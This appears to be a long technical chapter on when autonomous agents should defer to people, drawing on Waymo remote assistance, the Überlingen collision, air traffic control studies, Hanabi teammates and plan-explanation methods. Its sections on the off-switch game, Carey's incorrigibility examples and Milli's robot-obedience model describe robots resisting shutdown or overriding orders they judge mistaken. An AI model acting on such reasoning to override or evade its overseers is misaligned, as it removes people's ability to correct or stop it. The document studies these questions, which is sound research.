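Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whose answer an agent should use, because the choice matters only when the person and the agent disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the agent is right 90 percent of the time, the person is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the agent is

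$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

The agent is right in 69 percent of disagreements, so an agent that always deferred to the person would lower its accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. The person's answer is still useful, because the two are right about 97 percent of the time when they agree, and a disagreement is a sign that the case needs a closer look.

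This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to be wrong in every case. Now suppose that in 100 of 1,000 cases the person can see something the agent can't, such as a stop arm hidden from the vehicle's cameras. The numbers below keep the overall accuracies at 90 and 80 percent:

| | Ordinary cases | Cases where the agent lacks a key fact | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
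| Agent right | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Person right | 78% | 98% | 80% |
| Disagreements | 223 | 55 | 278 |
| Agent right when they disagree | 84% | 2% | 68% |

The average over all disagreements has hardly changed, and the agent is still right more often than the person. But where the agent lacks a key fact, the person is right in 98 percent of disagreements. An agent that could tell when it lacked a key fact would follow the person in those cases and its own judgment in the rest, and would get 953 cases right instead of 900.

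An agent often can't tell that it is missing something, though it may have a clue, such as a lorry blocking its camera. The person can also give a reason that the agent can test, rather than just saying "No". If the person says "No, the lights are off and the arm is folded in", a vehicle can check both claims against its own images.

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure also asks harder questions than average. Suppose the agent is right 90 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on the questions it sends to a person. If the person is still right 80 percent of the time on those questions, the person is right in 73 percent of their disagreements. Waymo says its vehicles sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, so this pattern may not hold for all of their questions. A general accuracy figure for the vehicle or its assistants therefore can't establish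 who is more likely to be right about a school bus.

At Überlingen, TCAS had coordinated with the Boeing, so its instruction took into account what that aircraft was about to do, which the controller did not know.

### Why an agent might accept being stopped

So far, the person and the agent have disagreed about facts. They can also disagree about what is worth doing. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this problem by asking whether a robot whose only goal is to serve a person would let that person switch it off.

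The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. It doesn't know $U$, which could be negative, but it has a probability for each possible value. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the person knows $U$ and switches the robot off exactly when $U$ is negative. Then

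$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without the person. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better unless the robot is certain whether the action would help or harm.

Suppose the search robot could save time by breaking down a door, but doesn't know whether the commander would accept the damage. It estimates a 0.6 probability that breaking the door is worth +10 to the commander and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of +2. Waiting for the commander has an expected value of +6, because the commander would allow the action if it were worth +10 and block it, for a value of 0, if it were worth −10. The robot accepts the off switch because the commander's use of it is evidence of what the commander wants.

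Real commanders sometimes make the wrong choice. If this happens with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good should wait only if the commander errs less than 5 percent of the time. When the stakes are equal, the robot should therefore defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does, which agrees with the calculation about disagreements.

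The answer changes a great deal when the stakes are unequal. If breaking the door might lose 100 points instead of 10, because someone is lying behind it, the robot that is 95 percent sure should wait when the commander tells it to, even if the commander is wrong a third of the time. This is a good argument for obeying an order to stop from a fairly unreliable person when the action could be disastrous.

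The Austin vehicle behaved much like the robot in the game. It waited, and a person told it, in effect, to go ahead. How reliable would that person have to be? Suppose driving on saves 1 point if the signals are off and loses 100 if they are on, and the vehicle starts out 90 percent sure they are on. Following the assistant's answer beats staying put only if

$$0.1(1-e) - 0.9 \times 100e > 0$$

so the assistant must be wrong less than about once in 900 answers. If the vehicle had been only 10 percent sure that the signals were on, one error in 12 would be acceptable. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vehicle should require much stronger evidence before it drops a precaution than before it takes one.

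The off-switch argument also depends on the robot being appropriately uncertain about what people want. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed examples in which a programming error in the robot's model of human preferences removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. A robot that is confidently wrong about those preferences will treat the command as a mistake. Waiting for permission, as the robot does in the off-switch game, can also be dangerous. A crew that waited for the controller's permission to climb away from the Boeing would have used up the seconds it needed.

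### When disobeying helps

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider ordinary orders as well as commands to stop. They point out that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders that usually, but not always, match what the person really prefers. One robot obeys every order, while another uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences and does what best fits the estimate.

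A robot with a correct model of the person giving orders can do better by sometimes disobeying, but only if that person makes mistakes. Suppose a commander always prefers either the careful route or the fast one, and gives the matching order 80 percent of the time. Each order for the careful route multiplies the odds that the commander prefers it by four. Starting from even odds, five such orders raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. If the sixth order is for the fast route, the odds fall only to 256 to 1, so the robot should conclude that the commander misspoke and take the careful route. Over many orders, an obedient robot does what the commander wants 80 percent of the time, while a robot that has learned the preference gets close to 100 percent.

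Suppose the commander ordered the fast route because fire had reached the stairs, but the robot's model doesn't include fire. Its calculation stays the same, so it is just as confident that the order was a slip, and it disobeys the order it most needed to follow. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that the gain from disobedience can turn into a loss when the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, mainly making the robot slower to learn and more obedient in the meantime.

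Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should start by obeying and check whether its model can explain the early orders. If it would have rejected many of them, that is a reason to doubt the model rather than the person. This test is sensible, but it would fail in the fire example, where the commander's first five orders fitted the model perfectly and the missing feature mattered only on the sixth. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. That seems right for household preferences but less convincing for collision avoidance, where the machine has a narrow task and good measurements, and the person may lack information the machine has.

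### Four possible rules

The table applies four simple rules to the two incidents, supposing for comparison that TCAS had been flying the Tupolev itself.

| Rule | Over Überlingen | In Austin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Descends, as the crew did | Drives past the bus | Every human mistake takes effect |
| Obey only commands to stop | Climbs | Stays until its sensors indicate that the signals are off | Ignores good advice to go |
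| Weigh advice | Probably climbs, because the controller can't see its instruction | Depends on its belief and its trust in the assistant | Needs good estimates of both |
| Ask again | Runs out of time | Gets a second opinion | The second person may repeat the mistake |

An agent that always obeys is easy to predict, and it leaves no doubt about who made the decision. Always obeying makes sense when the person is usually right in disagreements and has time to assess the situation properly. Neither condition held for the Zurich controller, who was working at two screens.

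If an agent obeys every command to stop, the person overseeing it only has to see that something is wrong. Carey argues for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, well-tested component instead of on the robot's whole model of human preferences. That would protect against a robot that is confident but wrong. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so "stop" has to mean moving to the safest state available. Obeying stop commands also doesn't help when an agent is too cautious. In the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo vehicle might have blocked its junction for longer if it had ignored a person's confirmation that it could go.

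Weighing advice, as in the belief-updating method, can handle both excessive caution and excessive confidence. Once the designers include the stakes, it also treats "stay" and "go" differently without a separate rule. But nobody outside the agent can easily predict whether a suggestion will change what the agent does, which matters most when several agents have to coordinate. If two aircraft each weighed the controller's instruction against TCAS and came to different conclusions, they could collide as the Tupolev and the Boeing did. A fixed rule that everyone knows can therefore be safer than case-by-case judgement, even if the judgement is right more often.

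Asking again does little harm when the agent is already in a safe position, as the Austin vehicle was. With the same invented stakes, an assistant who is wrong once in 100 answers isn't reliable enough to justify driving past the bus. Two such assistants who both say "No" are reliable enough if their errors are independent, because both would be wrong only once in 10,000. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both see glare on the same camera, the pair isn't reliable enough either. A different camera angle or a more specific question ("Is the stop arm folded against the bus?") might help more than asking another person.

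No single rule suits every agent. An agent should nearly always accept a command to move to a safer state. If waiting is safe, it should ask again before following advice that removes a precaution. When agents must coordinate within seconds, everyone should follow one rule they know beforehand, and there is a better case for giving priority to TCAS than to a controller who can't see its instructions. ICAO also proposed studying ways to show controllers automatically when a crew has received a TCAS instruction, which could prevent some disagreements.

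### What data would settle the choice

The most useful evidence would be a record of disagreements. For each one, the company would need the agent's answer and confidence before the advice arrived, the person's answer, what each of them could see, what the agent did, and which answer was correct. Questions of fact are fairly easy to score, because reviewers can watch a recording and check whether the bus's signals were on, whichever answer the vehicle followed. Suggested routes are harder to score, because nobody knows what would have happened on the route the vehicle didn't take.

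About 80 disagreements are enough for a reasonable estimate, as with an overseer's detection rate. If the person and the agent disagree on 26 percent of questions, collecting that many takes a little over 300 questions. A robotaxi fleet could probably do this quickly for common situations, though questions about school buses would take longer. The company should score each type of question separately, since an average can hide a small group of cases in which the person is nearly always right.

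Waymo has at least part of this record. It told Markey in a letter that it logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle and measures whether assistants answer correctly. But it won't disclose how often human input changes the vehicle's plan, which it considers a trade secret, and it publishes no error rate for either the assistants or the vehicles. Waymo also says in the letter that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. Those cases would be valuable too, because the vehicle settled on an answer without being influenced by the assistant's.

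Companies could also test their assurances by replaying recorded scenes in a simulator and giving the vehicle wrong advice. Waymo says it checks in every software release that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths. It could publish the shares of unsafe and of good suggestions they refuse, since the first figure means little without the second. The tests should include false answers to factual questions. If a vehicle received 300 wrong answers about school buses without failing, its failure rate could still be up to about 1 percent, which is too high for a vehicle that meets such buses every school day.

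## Why sound decisions can look wrong to people

A person may object to an agent's decision because it is bad, or because it is good for a reason they can't see. Suppose the commander expects the search robot to enter the east wing, and it turns west instead. At least five things could explain the turn:

| Cause | What happened in the robot's case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has information the person lacks | It picked up tapping from the west | The sound recording |
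| It looks further ahead | Fire will soon close the west wing, and the east can wait | The later steps of its plan |
| It weighs goals differently | Its designers gave a high penalty for breaking doors, and the east wing is locked | The scores in its reward |
| It follows a convention from training with other machines | Its training partners always took the east wing | The behaviour of those partners |
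| It is mistaken | The tapping was an echo | Evidence from another source |

The commander sees the same turn on the video in every case, but has reason to leave the robot alone if it detected real tapping and to call it back if it detected an echo. The causes can also combine, since a robot may detect real tapping and still give it too much weight.

The first step of a good plan can look like a mistake when judged by itself. Suppose a robot is searching for a casualty who is in a near room with probability 0.6 or a far room with probability 0.4. Each room takes four minutes to search, and fire will cut off the far room in five. If the robot starts with the near room, it won't have time to search the far one, so it finds the casualty 60 percent of the time. If it starts with the far room, it can search both. But a commander who judges only the first move will see the robot choose the room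 where the casualty is less likely to be.

Even when an agent makes the decision people expect, the decision doesn't show them how the agent reasoned. For example, a robot that goes east as expected may be relying on a broken microphone. Westin (2017) notes in *Strategic Conformance* that different strategies can lead to the same solution, and similar strategies to different ones.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

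The same match also shows why people shouldn't trust every strange move a strong program makes. In the fourth game, AlphaGo lost after playing a 79th move that commentators judged a mistake. Its 48th move in the fifth game looked like a similar mistake, though Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, thought it might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but the win doesn't show that the move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move.

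### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, an air traffic control problem often has no agreed best answer. If two aircraft are on crossing paths at the same height, a controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Turning one behind the other needs little further monitoring, while turning both splits the delay between them. *Strategic conformance* is the match between a machine's way of solving such a problem and its user's.

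The European MUFASA project tested whether this match affects acceptance. No software could reliably imitate an individual controller, so the researchers used recordings. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them still in training, first solved simulated conflicts by hand. Three weeks later they faced the same conflicts, but the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints. This time, an apparently automated system suggested a solution, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

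Half the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The others replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but involved a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction of turn. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, first reported the experiment, and Westin gives the full figures:

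| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Since the colleagues' solutions were workable, this is good evidence that people reject sound advice more often when it differs from what they would do.

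The controllers also rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases, or 25 percent, compared with 43 percent for their colleagues' solutions. If they would have rejected about 25 percent of any suggestions, the mismatch would account for only about 18 of those 43 percentage points, and more than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions would have some other cause.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they didn't fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people are checking the advice less.

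### Three possible explanations

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn considered three possible reasons why controllers had rejected their own solutions: inconsistency, bias against the source of the advice, and the display. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part in the study.

The researchers measured consistency by giving each controller the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among others. Ten of the 14 controllers solved it consistently, by at least one of four definitions. They were consistent about the general plan, such as whether to send an aircraft behind or in front of the other, but less so about details such as the direction and size of the turn. Seven controllers consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, yet nobody named that solution when later asked their preference.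 A system that learned from their actions would therefore give different advice from one that learned from their answers.

Westin and colleagues think inconsistency could explain why controllers rejected 25 percent of their own solutions. It probably explains some of these rejections, but is unlikely to explain all of them. Controllers rejected only 43 percent of other controllers' solutions, which the researchers had picked because they differed from the controller's own. If controllers rejected their own outdated solutions at about the same rate, their preferences would have to have changed in 58 percent of cases (0.25 / 0.434) for inconsistency alone to explain the rejections.

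The test for bias was inconclusive. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates for the two supposed sources could barely differ. The controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, though the solutions were identical. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance is a poor measure of agreement.

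Nine trainees used two versions of a display that marks safe directions around an aircraft, one showing only the aircraft's current speed and the other its full range of speeds. Trainees found the fuller version easier to understand, but it made no difference to how many suggestions they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not.

*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports that the trainee study found no significant effect of conformance. A difference of two suggestions is far too small to confirm the Shannon result, but 36 suggestions are too few to refute it. Trainees may also have less settled habits for the suggestions to match.

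### Matching the controller with machine learning

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice based on machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and used the data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). "Personal" advice imitated the individual controller, "group" advice imitated the controllers collectively, and "optimised" advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of the controllers' preferences. The researchers also varied how much the display showed about the reason for the advice.

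The results depended on the place and the conflict:

| Simulation | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference between the types |
| Sweden, conflict A | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

This result may not count against strategic conformance, because the personal advice imitated the controllers poorly. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In one Italian condition, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the personal advice was.

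Many disagreements with the optimised advice were probably about how much safety margin to leave, which is a difference in goals rather than a mistake by either side. Aircraft at the same height in such airspace must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. For conflict A, the optimised advice aimed for 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden because the researchers had given the software different options, so what counted as optimal partly depended on the designers' choices. In Italian conflict B, with the most informative display, controllers whose usual margin was close to the advised one typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

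Showing controllers more of the reasoning behind the advice had no overall effect. In Italian conflict B, it raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice. The added information included the margin the software was aiming for, so controllers could more easily tell when they disliked that margin. Westin and colleagues reasonably conclude that such information should help people make an informed decision, even if they accept less advice.

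### A teammate people disliked

Agents that train with other machines can develop habits that only those machines can interpret. Researchers study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players can give only a few simple hints, such as which cards are red, so good partners read extra meaning into each one. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together, apparently because each had learned conventions that the others did not share.

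For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules that programmers had written. Other-Play learned the game by a method meant to prevent private conventions, but some versions still developed them, such as giving a colour hint to signal that they would discard their fifth card.

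The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, and thought it was the better player. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did. Three participants reached 24 of the possible 25 points in a game with Other-Play. All three strongly preferred SmartBot, even though their total scores were higher with Other-Play (57 against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35).

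People were therefore poor judges of which partner helped them score, but their complaints may still have had a basis. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one participant no longer saw the point of working with it. In earlier tests by other researchers, Other-Play averaged 22.5 points with AI partners it had not trained with and 15.8 with people. Pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that Other-Play and its human partners often misunderstood each other.

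Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. Some learned agents were now among the highest rated, including one that plays only from the facts of the game, without conventions, so people don't seem to object to learned agents as such. The score a person and an agent achieved together was still a weak guide to how much the person liked the agent, accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

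Participants could also press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43 percent were for cards the agent had enough information to know were unplayable, so people evidently noticed some real errors. The other 57 percent were for plays that were not plainly wrong by this test, and could have been subtle mistakes, private conventions or good play.

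### The price of acting as people expect

Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that only look bad, or warning people about those moves and explaining them beforehand. Such training should make agents easier to work with, but it could also eliminate moves like AlphaGo's 37th.

Whether a surprising decision is worth proposing depends on how much better it is. If an unusual route saves 10 miles compared with the controller's own plan, and controllers accept it as often as the Shannon controllers accepted their colleagues' solutions, the average saving is about 5.7 miles. A more familiar route that controllers accept 75 percent of the time has to save more than 7.5 miles to beat that average. An exact copy of the controller's plan saves no miles even if it is always accepted, although it may save a little time.

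Imitation also reproduces the person's errors, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge. If a controller regularly overlooks slow climbers and the agent has learned to do the same, neither will catch the mistake. An agent that imitates one controller may also surprise the next, which matters because controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic. Agents should therefore usually follow a shared procedure rather than personal habits.

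Westin and colleagues propose that a new system start by closely matching its user and then gradually introduce better solutions as trust develops. This could help a good system get past early resistance. But people would first trust the system because its solutions matched their own, which is little evidence that its later, different advice is good. Westin also warns that personalised systems can increase trust regardless of how well they perform. A better option is to let controllers set the safety margin and have the software find the best solution within it. That would remove a disagreement about goals without making the agent copy the rest of the controller's plan.

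Some conventions also protect against dangers that simple performance measures don't capture. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested two prototype agents on simulator exams from the British air traffic service's basic training course. Hawk used rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searched for efficient routes. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent in January 2025. Hawk scored higher for controlling technique, partly because its solutions looked more like what the course teaches. Falcon got every aircraft to its agreed exit, but its plans were less orderly and repeatable.

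Falcon failed on safety even though it never let two aircraft get too close. The course requires instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Suppose an aircraft 1,000 feet below another has one minute to climb to 1,000 feet above it before their paths cross. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, as predicted, the plan works. At 1,500 feet a minute, it is only 500 feet above, half the required distance. An instructor would want it to stay below until the other aircraft had passed. The instructors were therefore right to object to a plan that depended on everything going as predicted, even if nothing went wrong.

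Hawk also kept aircraft apart but failed on safety. In August 2025, a version revised by its developers passed the other three subjects but failed safety again. Three runs per test are too few to show that rule-based agents are better in general, and Carvell and colleagues report no second test of Falcon. The instructors' judgements were fairly consistent, though. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, and they agreed about as well on the agents as on human trainees.

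Researchers could test whether an unusual plan is better than the conventional one by running both through thousands of simulations with different winds, climb rates and delays in pilots' responses. If the unusual plan saved distance and kept aircraft apart at least as reliably, controllers who rejected it would be making aircraft fly farther for no gain in safety. Their habit of choosing the conventional plan would be justified, despite the extra miles, if the unusual plan failed more often.

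## How an agent can justify a surprising decision

A commander who expected the search robot to go east and sees it turn west usually wants to know why it didn't go east. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that most questions about plans take this form. They showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90 percent of all 168 asked why the plan did one thing rather than another.

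### Replanning with the person's alternative

A *contrastive explanation* says why the agent did one thing rather than an alternative that the person names. Krarup and colleagues' software produces one by turning the person's question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include this action" or "this action must happen at least eight minutes later". It adds the constraint to the planner's model of the task, and the same planner solves the restricted problem. The person then sees the original and new plans side by side, with the costs and differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either one.

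The running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets to new shelves. In the planner's solution, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a person might ask why Tom doesn't take it. If the planner has to make Tom take it, the job takes 23.5 minutes. Tom can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so it has to drive to the destination, prepare the shelf, go back for the pallet and then deliver it. Meanwhile, Jerry waits 11 minutes for Tom to clear the shelf where the first pallet belongs.

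The same method can compare risks. In the earlier example of the near and far rooms, a commander who asked why the robot didn't start with the near room would see that starting there lowers the chance of finding the casualty from 100 to 60 percent.

Replanning also tests the person's suggestion, which can improve the plan because planners often run out of time before they find the best one. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the restricted plans were better than the original, in one case by a third. So a commander who asks before overriding may learn whether the override would make the plan worse or better. For 86 of the questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, but a failed search doesn't show that the suggestion was impossible.

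The planner may also satisfy the constraint without doing what the person had in mind. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner added a pointless trip to prepare it and then carried on as before, producing a 23.0-minute plan. They then required that preparing the shelf contribute to the goal. In the resulting 29.0-minute plan, Tom put a pallet on shelf 4 and immediately picked it up again. A person who compared either plan with the original would learn little about whether shelf 4 could be useful.

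A more serious limit is that both plans come from the same model. If the model leaves out a sagging roof, the comparison will too. The commander can't ask about the roof either, because the constraint has to be written in the planner's vocabulary.

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the software to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the highlighted comparison and half saw the two plans without it. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with the comparison and 3 without. This is weak evidence that the method works, since Krarup and colleagues measured participants' satisfaction, not whether they understood the plan correctly. Several participants wanted the logic behind each choice as well as its consequences. The group with the comparison spent an average of 24 minutes on a plan that takes 20 minutes to carry out, so an incident commander would need something much faster.

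### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Comparing plans helps less when the person's alternative is impossible. Suppose the search robot takes a nine-minute route to a casualty, although the commander's map shows a four-minute route through a corridor. The robot has found rubble blocking the corridor, but the map doesn't show it. If the commander asks why the robot didn't use the corridor, the planner can only report that it found no plan that uses it, but the commander needs to know about the rubble.

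*Model reconciliation* explains a plan by correcting the differences between the agent's picture of the task and the person's that make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it with two models. The robot's model, $M^R$, contains the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The commander's model, $M^H$, covers the same things as the commander understands them. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. For the nine-minute route,

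$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*(M^R) = 9, \qquad C(\pi, M^H) = 9 > C^*(M^H) = 4$$

The route is the best one in the robot's model, but looks five minutes too long in the commander's. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns $M^H$ into a new model $\hat{M}$ in which the robot's plan is the cheapest:

$$C(\pi, \hat{M}) = C^*(\hat{M})$$

Each correction must agree with the robot's model, and the shortest explanation uses the fewest corrections possible. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), keeps essentially the same definition.

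The robot could instead send the commander every difference between the two models, but most of them may be irrelevant. Suppose the commander also doesn't know that the lift is broken. The route by lift would have taken 12 minutes, so mentioning the lift would not make the nine-minute route look better. The robot only needs to tell the commander that rubble blocks the corridor.

For another commander, it might not be. Suppose there is also a back door, which is locked, and a route through it would take six minutes if it were open. The right explanation of the same route then depends on who is listening:

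| What the commander doesn't know | Best route in the commander's model | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The rubble and the broken lift | Corridor, 4 minutes | Rubble blocks the corridor |
| The rubble, the locked door and the broken lift | Corridor, 4 minutes | Rubble blocks the corridor, and the back door is locked |
| The locked door and the broken lift | Back door, 6 minutes | The back door is locked |

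If the robot told the second commander only about the rubble, that commander would expect it to use the back door. The third commander already knows about the rubble and would learn nothing from hearing about it. The robot therefore has to estimate what each commander believes. It could track what it has reported and which map each commander is using. A question such as "why not the back door?" is also good evidence that the commander thinks the door is open.

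Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has the person's model, though they acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. Krarup and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the person supplies the alternative.

Finding the shortest explanation can take a long time. The software tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and has to work out the best plan after each change. Ten differences between the robot's model and the person's give 1,024 possible sets. On one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. In two of the three kinds of task that Chakraborti and colleagues tested, the explanation needed only one to three corrections out of ten, but in the third it needed four or five out of five. The researchers simulated the person's model by deleting random parts of the robot's, and did not test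 the explanations on people.

A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. An observer who doesn't know this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, and is satisfied to hear that it must do so before moving. When the observer later learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate crouching step. The observer doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. An explanation that covers both the crouching requirement and this side effect is longer, but no other true fact about the robot would then make the plan look wrong. The longer explanation seems better for someone who works with the robot every day, and the shorter one for someone who has only ten seconds.

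One explanation may be more useful than another of the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. A commander with a perfect map of a large building might still not see that the nine-minute route is the quickest. In that case, showing how long the commander's preferred route would take would help more than giving another fact about the building.

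These corrections move the person's model towards the robot's, which is a mistake if the robot is wrong. If the robot mistook a cloud of dust for rubble, its explanation would pass the error on to the commander. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person disputing a correction and changing the robot's model instead. To dispute one, the commander needs evidence to check, such as a photograph of the supposed rubble.

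### Splitting a learned score into parts

An agent with a learned policy often has no map or list of action effects that a person could compare with their own. Many such agents do estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward they expect after each action (see the earlier discussion of advice), but a single number per action explains very little. If turning left scores −18 and turning right −23, an air traffic controller learns only that the agent prefers left.

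*Reward decomposition* splits the number into parts that mean something to people. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Juozapaitis and co-workers with using it in 2019 to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Before training, the designers divide the reward into named types, such as safety, time and fuel. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type and chooses the action with the highest sum. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022),

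$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the types of reward. Suppose an agent advises turning an aircraft left, and the controller would have turned it right:

| Part of the expected reward | Left | Right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2 | −14 | +12 |
| Passenger comfort | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Time | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| Fuel | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | −18 | −23 | +5 |

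The left turn is slower and burns more fuel, but the agent expects it to be much safer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a different survey with the same main title, describes charts that show these differences and a shorter alternative called a minimal sufficient explanation. This is usually the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the safety advantage of 12 alone outweighs the combined loss of 8, so the agent could report only that it chose left for safety.

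The split helps the controller tell whether they disagree with the agent about facts, because they think the right turn is just as safe, or about goals, because they accept the safety figure but care more about delay. The right turn would score higher if delay mattered more than twice as much as the designers assumed. This threshold is approximate, because an agent trained with different priorities would also act differently after the turn.

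Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, built a simulated agent that keeps aircraft apart, using one estimate for safety and another for reaching the destination. They report that separating the two improved the agent's performance and made it easier to explain.

But the safety score doesn't identify the danger. The −14 could come from a climbing aircraft, a storm or a quirk of the training data, and the controller would respond differently to each. The 2022 survey similarly concludes that such explanations need further steps before people can act on them. The designers also have to choose the parts before training. If they combine noise over a town and collision risk in one part, nobody can separate the two afterwards.

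Work on explaining advice to air traffic controllers is still at an early stage. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. The agent loses 200 points if it enters the zone and earns 200 if it leaves the square exactly at the target. For the first few miles off target, each mile reduces that reward by 10.

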